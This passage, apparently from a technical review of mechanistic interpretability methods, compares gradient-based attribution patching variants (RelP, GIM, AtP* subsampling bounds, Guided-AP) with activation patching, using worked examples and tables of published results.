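| Layer normalisation | Includes the change in the standard deviation | Treats the standard deviation as a constant |
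| GELU and similar functions | Uses the slope at the clean input | Uses the clean output divided by the clean input |
| Attention | Includes changes in the attention weights and values | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two computed values | Adds the slopes through both factors | Halves that sum |
| Linear layer | Uses the weights | Uses the weights, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

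Apart from bias terms, the rules for the nonlinear steps are exact when a patch sets a step's whole input to zero. Activation patching usually inserts the value from another prompt instead, and the rules are then not guaranteed to be exact. In the earlier example of a neuron whose input rises from −3 to 2, the RelP rule estimates that the output increases by 0.007. The ordinary estimate is −0.06 and the true increase is 1.96, so the RelP rule gets the sign right but still misses nearly all of the increase.

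The attention rule has a larger drawback. Treating the attention weights as constants stops any signal from reaching the queries and keys, so their estimates are all zero. The estimates for earlier components also leave out their effect on where later heads attend. Researchers can choose a different rule for attention, but Jafari and colleagues list the need to choose rules for each model as a limitation of RelP.

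### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 indirect object identification pairs. They used eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, and patched the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Across the models, RelP consistently did better than attribution patching on the residual stream and MLP outputs, but the improvement was smaller on attention outputs.

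A few outliers may account for the correlation of 0.006. In GPT-2 small, RelP's improvement is easiest to see at the first MLP layer, the only one where Nanda had found bad estimates. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 1 if every RelP estimate were half the true effect.

The gains are largest for whole layers and the residual stream, which have so few sites that researchers can patch them directly. RelP would save much more compute on neurons, but the comparison with activation patching didn't test individual neurons.

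The pattern fits the toy model in which freezing the normalisation scale helps with large patches. But RelP changes several rules at once, so we can't tell from the test how much of the improvement comes from normalisation.

The evidence on neurons comes from testing whole circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which developed RelP concurrently, ranked neurons with it and with ten-point integrated gradients. RelP used a tenth of the backward passes and did better in almost all settings. About 200 of its top neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Jafari and colleagues also found that RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M.

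The choice of rule greatly changes which components a researcher finds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP with integrated gradients computed as the whole input moves from corrupted to clean. The two methods' component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (56%) when both came from integrated gradients. The study didn't compare either method's scores with true patching effects, so it can't show which method was closer to them.

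### When two tokens are equally useful

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses a different problem, estimating the effect of changing several interacting parts of a model together. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

Their main example is softmax redistribution, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to two tokens that carry the same useful information. If either token's score falls alone, softmax shifts attention to the other token, and the head's output hardly changes. Each score therefore looks unimportant, although the output would change a lot if both fell.

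For example, suppose the two useful tokens each have a score of 5 and a third, useless token has a score of 0. The useful tokens each get a weight of 0.498, and the third gets 0.003. If the metric is the total weight on the useful tokens, it starts at 0.997. Lowering one useful token's score by 10 reduces the metric only to 0.993, but lowering both scores by 10 reduces it to 0.013.

The gradient is small for the same reason. The gradient with respect to any attention score depends on how much the metric increases when attention moves to that token from the others. Here nearly all of that attention would come from the other useful token, so the metric would barely increase.

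In an ordinary saturated head, attribution patching misses an effect that activation patching would find. Here, activation patching also finds almost no effect for either score, which is correct when only one of them changes.

Queries are an exception because patching one query changes all the scores at its position. If the corrupted query lowers both useful scores by 10, activation patching measures the full drop of 0.983. The QK fix also gives the exact change in attention, while plain attribution patching estimates a drop of only 0.033.

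Edin and colleagues looked for redistribution among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most. They counted cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input had such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone. This shows that redistribution occurs in real models, but the counts don't measure how much of a model's important attention it affects.

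### The three changes in GIM

GIM's first change flattens the softmax in the backward pass. It divides every score by a temperature of 2, recomputes the attention weights, and computes the gradient from the new weights. In the example, the third token's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039, so the slope for each useful token becomes about 11 times larger.

| Patch | True effect | Plain estimate | Estimate with temperature 2 |
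|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one useful score by 10 | −0.003 | −0.017 | −0.189 |
| Lower both useful scores by 10 | −0.983 | −0.033 | −0.379 |

The change brings the estimate closer to the joint effect but further from the individual one. Edin and colleagues found the same improvement for joint effects in real models. They developed the rule by trial and error and chose the temperature using results from Gemma-2-2B on two datasets. Much higher temperatures made the scores worse.

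GIM also freezes the normalisation scale. Edin and colleagues treat the rescaling that follows a component's removal as another form of compensation to exclude from the component's score. Activation patching includes the effect of this rescaling, so freezing the scale also changes what the method estimates.

The remaining change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values that it has computed. The paper's example has an input *X* = 3, a query of 4*X* = 12 and a key of 5*X* = 15, whose product is 180. Setting *X* to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient adds the slope through the query to the slope through the key, 60 + 60 = 120, which gives an estimate of −360. Halving it gives the right answer, but the same rule fails for other patches:

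| Patch | True effect | Plain estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* from 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| *X* from 3 to 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |
| Query alone from 12 to 0 | −180 | −180 | −90 |

Edin and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call the rule an oversimplification because a head or neuron supplies only some of the input to a later query and key, and may affect one much more than the other.

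GIM halves the signal wherever the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, or one branch by the other in the gated MLP layers of many recent models. An effect that passes through the values of three later heads therefore counts for an eighth as much, while a component's direct effect on the output keeps its full size. This can change both the scale of components' scores and their ranking.

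Edin and colleagues tested the contribution of each change by scoring input tokens. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average fall in the model's output, so a larger number is better. These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.37 | 0.49 |
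| Without halving | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The softmax change made the least difference here, although it is the new part of GIM. Adding it alone to ordinary gradients lowered the Llama result from 0.45 to 0.25. The three changes work much better together than separately.

### Better circuits, worse estimates for single heads

The published results for GIM seem to contradict each other. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks the edges between components, keeps a given share of them as the circuit, and replaces the activations on the rest with corrupted ones. The benchmark measures how much of the model's original performance the circuit recovers, averaged over many circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. It beat both in all 11 combinations of model and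 task.

A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because it leaves out edges that work against that answer. A second measure is how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance. On this, GIM only tied with integrated gradients at 0.07 (lower is better), and plain attribution patching was close behind at 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure gives methods worse scores for correctly identifying harmful edges. The two results show that GIM is good at finding edges that help, but they don't show that its circuits describe the model more closely.

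In their study of attribution patching's errors, Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores for single attention heads with the true effects of patching them. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the error for the five most important heads was 55% with GIM and 18% with plain attribution patching. The exception was the year-range task in the same model, where the error was 41% with GIM and 44% with plain attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the true top five or top ten heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. For factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the top five, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching.

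Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang's test patches one head at a time, so a head should get a low score if the model can compensate when it is patched. The benchmark removes many edges together, so if two edges carry the same information, ranking edges by their individual effects may discard both, which makes the circuit fail. Ranking by joint effects is more likely to keep them.

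The benchmark's own results support this explanation. They include circuits that researchers chose by patching every edge separately, which gives the exact individual effects. If the benchmark rewarded accurate individual effects, these circuits should have done best. The table also includes Zhang and Wang's five-step curvature correction, which they tested on the same benchmark:

| Model and task | Plain attribution patching | Exact individual effects | Five curvature steps | GIM |
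|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, GIM beat the exact effects by a wide margin. The curvature correction, which is designed to approximate the exact effects, also beat them there, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the researchers ran the methods. But the multiple-choice result is hard to explain if accurate individual effects are enough to make a good circuit.

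The size of GIM's disadvantage on single heads is also in doubt. Zhang and Wang describe their version only as a change to the softmax's backward pass. If they left out GIM's other two changes, they tested the part that does least well alone. Their results are also not fully consistent. GIM was more accurate than plain attribution patching in their smaller test on Pythia-410M. Elsewhere in the paper, the rankings from the two methods agree with the true ranking equally well, to three decimal places, in two settings. This would be surprising if their scores differed as much as the error figures suggest.

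Even if a full version of GIM did better, it would be an awkward way to choose components for verification. Suppose it correctly gives high scores to two heads that can replace each other. Patching either head alone would have almost no effect, so a researcher who patched only one at a time would reject both as false positives. GIM's scores are more useful for choosing a whole circuit or groups of components to patch together.

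## How can a few exact measurements check and correct the estimates?

Patching the 1,000 components with the largest estimates gives their exact effects but leaves the rest unchecked. The reliability score that Zhang and Wang compute from gradients can flag doubtful estimates, but it can't rule out a large missed effect. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random sets of components to bound how large any missed effect could be. Zhang and colleagues measure the errors in a small sample of estimates and use them to correct the others.

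### Patching random sets of components

Subsampling, one of the methods that Kramár and colleagues compared with attribution patching, learns something about every component from each run. A run draws a random set that includes each component with the same small probability *p*, patches the whole set and records the effect. After many runs, each component has an estimate:

> estimated effect(*n*) = mean effect of the sets with *n* − mean effect of the sets without *n*

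For example, suppose A, B and C have effects of −4, −1 and 0, and the effect of a set is the sum of its members' effects:

| Set patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| A | −4 |
| B | −1 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B and C | −5 |

The mean effect is −4.5 for the sets with A and −0.5 for the sets without it, so the estimate for A is −4. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. These four sets are perfectly balanced, because B is in half of the sets with A and half of the sets without it. Random sets are balanced only on average, so the other members of each set add noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. This method saves no runs when there are only three components, but the same 10,000 runs can give an estimate for each of 86,000 attention components.

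Subsampling assumes that the effects in a set roughly add up, as they do in the table. When components interact, its estimates are biased. For example, if the metric is *a* × *b* and each patch lowers its component from 1 to 0, patching *a*, *b* or both lowers the metric by 1. Sets that include *a* have a mean effect of −1, and sets without it have a mean effect of −*p*, because a fraction *p* of them include *b*. The estimate for *a* is the difference, −1 + *p*. The true effect is −1, and the estimate is −0.5 at *p* = 0.5 and −0.99 at *p* = 0.01.

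Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the bias is *p* times the sum of a component's interactions with all the others. A small *p* reduces the contribution of each interaction, but a component may interact with thousands of others. If its interactions add up to +50, a *p* of 0.01 shifts its estimate by +0.5, so an effect of −1 would be estimated as −0.5.

Subsampling measures the average effect of patching a component in a run that also patches a random 1% of the others. For the neurons of Pythia-12B on the seven-token city prompt, that 1% is about 52,000 neurons. A model with so many altered neurons could respond to one more patch quite differently from the clean model.

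Lowering *p* also makes the estimates noisier, because fewer runs include each component. At *p* = 0.01, each component is in about 100 of 10,000 runs. Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03 after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse.

### Limiting the size of a missed effect

Kramár and colleagues turn subsampling into a diagnostic for AtP*. A researcher sets aside the top *K* components in the AtP* ranking, then tests whether any of the others could have an effect of at least some size *θ*:

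1. Run subsampling, and record the mean and standard deviation of the effects for the sets with and without each component.
2. Choose a value of *θ*. For each component outside the top *K*, assume that the true effect has size *θ* and the same sign as the subsampling estimate.
3. Calculate how likely it would then be for the estimate to fall at least as far below *θ* as it did. This probability is the component's p-value.
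4. Take the largest p-value. If it is below 1%, the test rejects, at 99% confidence, the claim that any remaining component has an effect of size *θ* or more.
5. Repeat with other values to find the smallest *θ* that the test rejects. This is the upper bound on missed effects.

Step 3 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the two groups have the same spread. Its statistic is

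> *t* = (*θ* − |estimate|) / √(*s*₊² / *n*₊ + *s*₋² / *n*₋)

where *s*₊ and *n*₊ are the standard deviation and number of the sets with the component, and *s*₋ and *n*₋ are the same for the sets without it. The denominator is the standard error of the estimate. The paper's appendix describes step 5 as a search for the largest *θ*, but this must be a slip, because the test also rejects every value above the bound.

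This test assumes a large effect and looks for evidence against it, because the researcher wants to rule out a large effect. Statistical tests usually start by assuming no effect.

The procedure amounts to giving every component an upper limit and taking the highest. The limit is the size of the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. With about 100 sets containing each component, the multiple is 2.36 for 99% confidence:

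| Component | Size of estimate | Standard error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The bound is 0.22. It comes from B, although A has the larger estimate, because the estimate for B is noisier.

This bound needs no adjustment for the number of components tested. Suppose component A really has the largest missed effect. The bound can be too low only if A's own limit is too low, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

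But the bound gets looser as the number of components grows. If none of 85,000 components had any effect, chance would still probably put the largest estimate about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the bound would be nearly 7 standard errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The test also requires the effects of the random sets to be roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true when they inspected the data. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the recorded effects, may be more reliable but would take more compute. The confidence level covers only sampling noise. If interactions bias the estimate for an important component towards zero, the bound can be too low no matter how many runs the researcher does.

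Kramár and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the effects of components outside the top 1,024 in the AtP* ranking, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, and compared them with the true effects. On a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest effect AtP* had missed reasonably early in the sampling. On a set of many pairs, AtP* had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs.

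The diagnostic takes relatively little compute compared with verification when both use a set of pairs. Verifying 1,024 components on one pair takes 1,024 runs, so 10,000 subsampling runs would take about ten times as much compute as verification. On 120 pairs, verification takes 122,880 runs, but subsampling can draw a new pair for each run, so 10,000 runs would add only about 8%. Differences between pairs make the estimates noisier, and 10,000 runs may not be enough, but Kramár and colleagues report that the diagnostic took substantially less compute than verification on a set of pairs. The bound then applies to mean effects across the pairs, so it doesn't rule out a component that matters on only a few of them.

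Kramár and colleagues suggest running the diagnostic when a researcher needs confidence that nothing important is missing, and skipping it when false negatives aren't a big concern.

### Correcting estimates from a shared error

The diagnostic doesn't change any of the estimates. Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses exact measurements to improve them. Patching a component gives its true effect and so also the error in its estimate:

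> error = true effect − estimate

Guided-AP relies on two patterns in these errors. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Across prompts for the same task, each component tends to have a similar error. In a small example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues also found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

Suppose five estimates on one prompt have errors (exact value minus estimate) of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.3 and −0.1. Adding the median error, 0.25, to every estimate changes the errors to −0.05, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and −0.35. The last estimate gets worse, but the total absolute error falls by more than half, from 1.15 to 0.50.

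A researcher doesn't know all the errors, so Guided-AP estimates the median from a sample. In the main tests on single prompts, it made 256 exact measurements in each layer:

1. Use attribution patching to estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
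3. Calculate the median error in the pilot sample.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot sample.
5. Keep the true effects of the 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If the last error in the example were −5 instead of −0.1, the median would still be 0.25, and adding it to each estimate would reduce the total absolute error from 6.05 to 5.40. The mean would be −0.79, and adding it would increase the total to 8.42. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the size of the difference depended on the task. With 64 pilot neurons in Gemma-2-9B, using the median reduced the error on IOI by 17.3%, compared with 5.0% for the mean. On facts, the reductions were 26.2% and 25.6%.

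A small pilot sample is enough even for a large layer, because the probability bound that Zhang and colleagues use doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Under this bound, the median of 64 measured errors has at least a 98.8% chance of lying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors. In Gemma-2-9B, the shift from the pilot sample achieved 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best possible shift.

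The sample has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues also tried verifying the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and using the median error in those estimates to correct the rest. This raised the error in eight of the nine combinations, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Neurons with large estimates have different errors from typical neurons, so their median error is a poor correction for the rest of the layer.

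### Results on single prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with plain verification, which spends the same running time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the others uncorrected. They tested three layers of each model. The last column gives the error that remained with Guided-AP, as a percentage of the total size of the true effects:

| Model and task | Neurons per layer | Prompts | Reduction in error | Remaining error |
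|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, IOI | 14,336 | 100 | 17.4% | 0.94% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 14,336 | 100 | 26.2% | 1.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, agreement | 14,336 | 100 | 19.9% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-14B, IOI | 17,408 | 52 | 24.0% | 1.34% |
| Qwen3-14B, facts | 17,408 | 56 | 12.3% | 0.57% |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement | 17,408 | 53 | 10.9% | 0.58% |
| Qwen3-32B, IOI | 25,600 | 10 | 17.3% | 1.09% |
| Qwen3-32B, facts | 25,600 | 31 | 17.5% | 1.09% |
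| Qwen3-32B, agreement | 25,600 | 40 | 13.7% | 0.66% |

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task. It was also more accurate in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, although the IOI result there comes from ten prompts.

Guided-AP also outperformed AtP* in the comparison on 30 prompts per task. It ran faster on all three tasks, and its errors were 0.95% on IOI, 1.23% on facts and 0.72% on agreement, which is 19% to 29% lower than with verification in the AtP* order. AtP* changes which neurons the researcher measures, while Guided-AP also changes the estimates for the roughly 14,000 unmeasured neurons, which account for most of the total error. The two methods could be combined, since the median shift can start from any estimates, but Zhang and colleagues tested the shift only with plain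 attribution patching.

A lower total error matters less for finding the most important neurons. Guided-AP and plain verification both found nearly all of the top ten. The correction adds the same small number to thousands of estimates, which hardly changes their order, and a pilot of 64 neurons has less than a 0.5% chance of including any particular false negative in a layer of 14,336. The correction is more useful for adding up many small effects, where a shared error would accumulate.

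How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the average error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B below 1%, plain verification had to patch 2,416 neurons per layer and took 16.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On agreement, plain verification reached the target with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On facts, plain verification needed 5,664 patches and 21.8 seconds, and Guided-AP did not reach the target.

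Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Activation patching subtracts the same clean metric from every patched result, so a rounding error in the clean metric shifts all the measured effects by the same amount. This could matter for neurons with tiny effects. Zhang and colleagues repeated the last step, from the final activations to the logits, in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. When they scored the same Guided-AP estimates against these more precise effects, the advantage over plain verification shrank to 10–23% in Gemma-2-9B and to only 4% on agreement in Qwen3-14B.

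When Zhang and colleagues also used the more precise values for the 256 measurements, the advantage in Gemma-2-9B returned to between 16% and 25%. So the neurons must share an error that doesn't come from rounding in the last step. The error could still come from rounding in earlier layers, because the rest of the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Correcting average effects

A researcher can use the errors on a few prompts to correct the average estimates for the others. Guided-AP first measures some components' exact effects on calibration prompts and calculates each component's mean error, which is the exact effect minus the estimate. It then adds that mean to the component's average estimate over the new prompts, without patching anything on them. If a head's errors on three calibration prompts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and its average estimate on the new prompts is 1.0, the corrected average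 is 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on all the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 50 calibration prompts for each task and measured the 32 heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, or 1,600 measurements in total. They then compared the corrected and uncorrected averages with the true averages over 100 new prompts:

| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
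|---|---|---|
| Facts | −75% | −79% |
| Agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The results for facts are impressive because the calibration covered only 13% of the heads in one model and 18% in the other, and the rest kept their original estimates. The heads' errors were also most consistent on this task. When Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts in half, the heads' errors in the two halves had a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.69 on IOI and about 0.6 on agreement. The improvements on agreement were too uncertain to show that calibration helped.

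The simpler method of using the 1,600 measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates. A head's effect can vary widely between prompts, and the estimates capture much of this variation. Suppose a head has true effects of 5 and 1 on two prompts and estimates of 4.7 and 0.7. A researcher who measures only the first prompt and uses the result as the average effect would get 5, but the true average is 3. The estimate for the first prompt is 0.3 too low, and adding 0.3 to the average estimate of 2.7 gives the true average.

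This works only if the error on the measured prompts is typical. A correction reduces the error in a component's average estimate only if it has the same sign as the component's true mean error and is less than twice as large. Calibration can fail to meet this condition because it measures a head only on prompts where the head's estimate is among the largest. If a head's error is 1 on one such prompt and 0 on two unmeasured prompts, its mean error is 0.33, but calibration adds 1 to the average estimate, which leaves an error of −0.67.

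Zhang and colleagues suggest that this selection bias caused the 52% increase on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The IOI test also mixed familiar prompts with ones that had new names or sentence patterns, so some of the errors may not have carried over to the new prompts. Measuring randomly chosen components on each calibration prompt would remove the selection bias, but most of the measurements would be of heads with little effect.

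Calibration takes extra compute, so it is worthwhile only if the corrections are used on enough prompts. For corrections that lowered the error, Zhang and colleagues project that this takes 527 to 2,744 prompts, depending on the model, the task and how they obtained the corrections. On a set of 100 prompts, using the same compute for verification gave a lower error in every case. The projections are based on measured running times and the errors on the 100 test prompts, not on analyses of thousands of prompts.

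### Choosing what to verify

The calibration prompts can also show which components to patch on later prompts. This requires a different property of the errors. Consider two heads on four prompts:

| Head | Errors | Mean error | Average size of error | Average size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

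Adding 0.3 to every estimate for head A removes its error, so patching A is unnecessary. No fixed correction helps with head B, because its errors have opposite signs and average to zero. B's estimates are still wrong by 0.5 on every prompt, so a researcher who needs accurate effects for individual prompts should patch B. Choosing which estimates to verify only requires predicting the size of the error that will remain, but correcting an estimate also requires knowing whether it is too high or too low.

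For a researcher who wants only the average over the four prompts, head B needs no attention at all, since its errors cancel.

Guided-AP therefore predicts the correction and the size of the remaining error separately. It predicts the error's size from the size of the estimate, then adjusts that prediction based on how large the head's errors were during calibration. The adjustment gets more weight as the head has more measurements, reaching half of its full weight at five. Zhang and colleagues set the correction to zero in their verification tests because the calibration favoured heads with large estimates. The tests therefore show only whether the method chooses better heads to patch.

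The benefit was small and unreliable. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, choosing 16 heads per prompt this way gave 12% less error than plain verification at the same projected compute for 10,000 prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it gave 29% more error, and on the factual prompts it gave 18% to 20% more. The heads with the largest estimates on the factual prompts already tended to have the largest errors, so calibration could improve little. Where learning to choose helped with 16 heads per prompt, the projected break-even point was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts.

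Zhang and colleagues also tried learning from curvature instead of exact measurements. A single Hessian-vector product for all the components mixes each one's own curvature with its interactions with the others, but multiplying the patches by random signs makes the interactions cancel on average. In the *a* × *b* example, neither component has any curvature of its own. The result for *a* is +1 if both patches get the same sign and −1 if they get opposite signs, so it averages to the correct value, zero.

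On factual prompts, this version, called ProbeCal, was better than the exact measurements for choosing heads. With 128 heads per prompt, it reduced the error by 31% to 35% compared with plain verification. When used to correct the average effects on factual prompts, it reduced the error by 46%, compared with 75% to 79% for exact measurements. Curvature at the clean activation accounts for only part of the error from a full patch, so it may be enough to show which heads have large errors but not how far to correct them.

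The list of important components can also get worse even when the average error falls. In one IOI test on Qwen3-8B, ProbeCal reduced the error by 11%, but the share of the true top ten heads identified fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. Researchers who only want to find those heads would do better to verify the largest estimates.

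## What are the scores used for, and what can they not show?

Researchers mainly use attribution patching to decide which parts of a model to study more closely. These may be attention heads or neurons, features that a second network has learned to extract from the activations, or the steps of a large model's computation on one prompt. Even a perfectly accurate score would show only the effect of changing a single component on particular prompts.

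### Shortlists for verification

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* as a filter to run before verification. The gradients come from the full model, so later attention weights and normalisation scales can respond to the change.

*Weight Patching* (2026) uses estimates in the same way for a related method, which patches a component's weights instead of its activations. Patching neurons exactly took on the order of 100,000 to 1,000,000 seconds (about one to twelve days), depending on model size, while the first-order estimates took at most a few tens of seconds. But only about two thirds of the 20 most important heads were also in the top 20 by estimate. A researcher who verified only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would miss six or seven of the most important ones, so the shortlist should be longer than the list they intend to keep.

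### Scoring learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of important neurons hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score learned features instead. They get these from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of fixed directions, with only a few active at a time:

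> *x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + bias + error

Each direction *v* is a feature, and *f* measures how active it is. The error is the part of *x* that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, and it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in their models.

Attribution patching treats each *f* as a component. Suppose the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric compares the log probabilities of "are" and "is". If a feature for plural nouns rises from 0 to 2 between the prompts, and the metric's slope with respect to that feature is 0.7, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The error also gets a score, so the scores for all the features and the error add up to the score for the whole activation.

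In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, each autoencoder had 64 features for every dimension of the activation, or nearly 600,000 features per token position across the model. Most are inactive on both prompts, so patching them has no effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that this sparsity can make exact patching practical again. In some successful autoencoders, only 10 to 20 features were active for every 500 neurons, leaving 20 to 50 times fewer components to patch. The gradient also estimates what an inactive feature would do if someone turned it on, which patching between two prompts can't do. Kramár and colleagues suggest using these estimates to find features for steering a model.

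Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they averaged gradients at ten points. Their formulas use the gradient through the full model, but their code blocks some gradients for practical reasons.

They then tested the selected features together. They kept the features whose scores exceeded a threshold, set everything else to its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

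> faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison is biased towards the features, because one error term can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms. The circuits that people can inspect may also explain much less. One that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

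The features were nevertheless useful for changing a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then reviewed the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Attribution made this practical by leaving few enough features for a person to review.

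### Tracing a model with fixed attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to draw a graph of how features affect one another on a single prompt. It studies an 18-layer model and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from sparsely active features.

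Their backward pass does not go through the full model. It holds the attention weights, the denominators in layer normalisation and the MLP outputs at their values on the prompt. With these fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features' activities. The score for the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

> edge(*s* → *t*) = activity of *s* × slope of *t*'s input with respect to *s*

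There is no corrupted prompt, so each score compares a feature's activity with zero, as in pruning. The fixed model is linear between one feature and the next, so the scores contain no error from curvature. But the original model may work differently. In particular, the graph shows what information attention moves between tokens but not why attention moves it. For example, when the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after its first letter, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

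They tested the graphs by changing features in the original model, usually to the negative of their normal activity. The results mostly agreed with the graphs. On the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. We would expect this if the model still got the size of the answer right but added 9 to 9 to find the last digit. The explanation works less well for the other number. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but adding 6 to 6 to find the last digit would give 92.

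These interventions also held attention at its original values, so they can reveal errors in how the transcoder represents the MLP layers, but not effects that depend on a change in attention. Checking for those effects would require repeating the interventions while allowing attention to change.

### Which variant to use

Kramár and colleagues base their advice on what the researcher wants to patch and whether the effect is for one prompt pair or an average over many:

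| Components | One prompt pair | Average over many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| MLP neurons | AtP* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Activation patching | Activation patching |

When there are too many layers and token positions to patch one by one, one suggestion is to patch fixed blocks of components for a single prompt pair and random sets of components for many pairs. Researchers who can tolerate missed components and false positives may be able to skip verification. This advice seems best supported for closely matched prompts, single heads or neurons, and a metric based on the probability of the next token.

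The 2026 results do not change the advice on queries and keys, because none of the new corrections has been tested on them. The case for AtP* is weaker for neurons. GradDrop took longer and hardly improved the results in Gemma-2-9B, so plain attribution patching followed by verification is a reasonable first choice even on one prompt pair.

A researcher who needs accurate effect sizes, not just a ranking, can now use Guided-AP, from Zhang and colleagues, instead of verifying only the top-ranked components. Curvature corrections are harder to recommend because they require so much computation. Zhang and Wang also developed their correction for changes to a single token and left changes to several tokens for future work.

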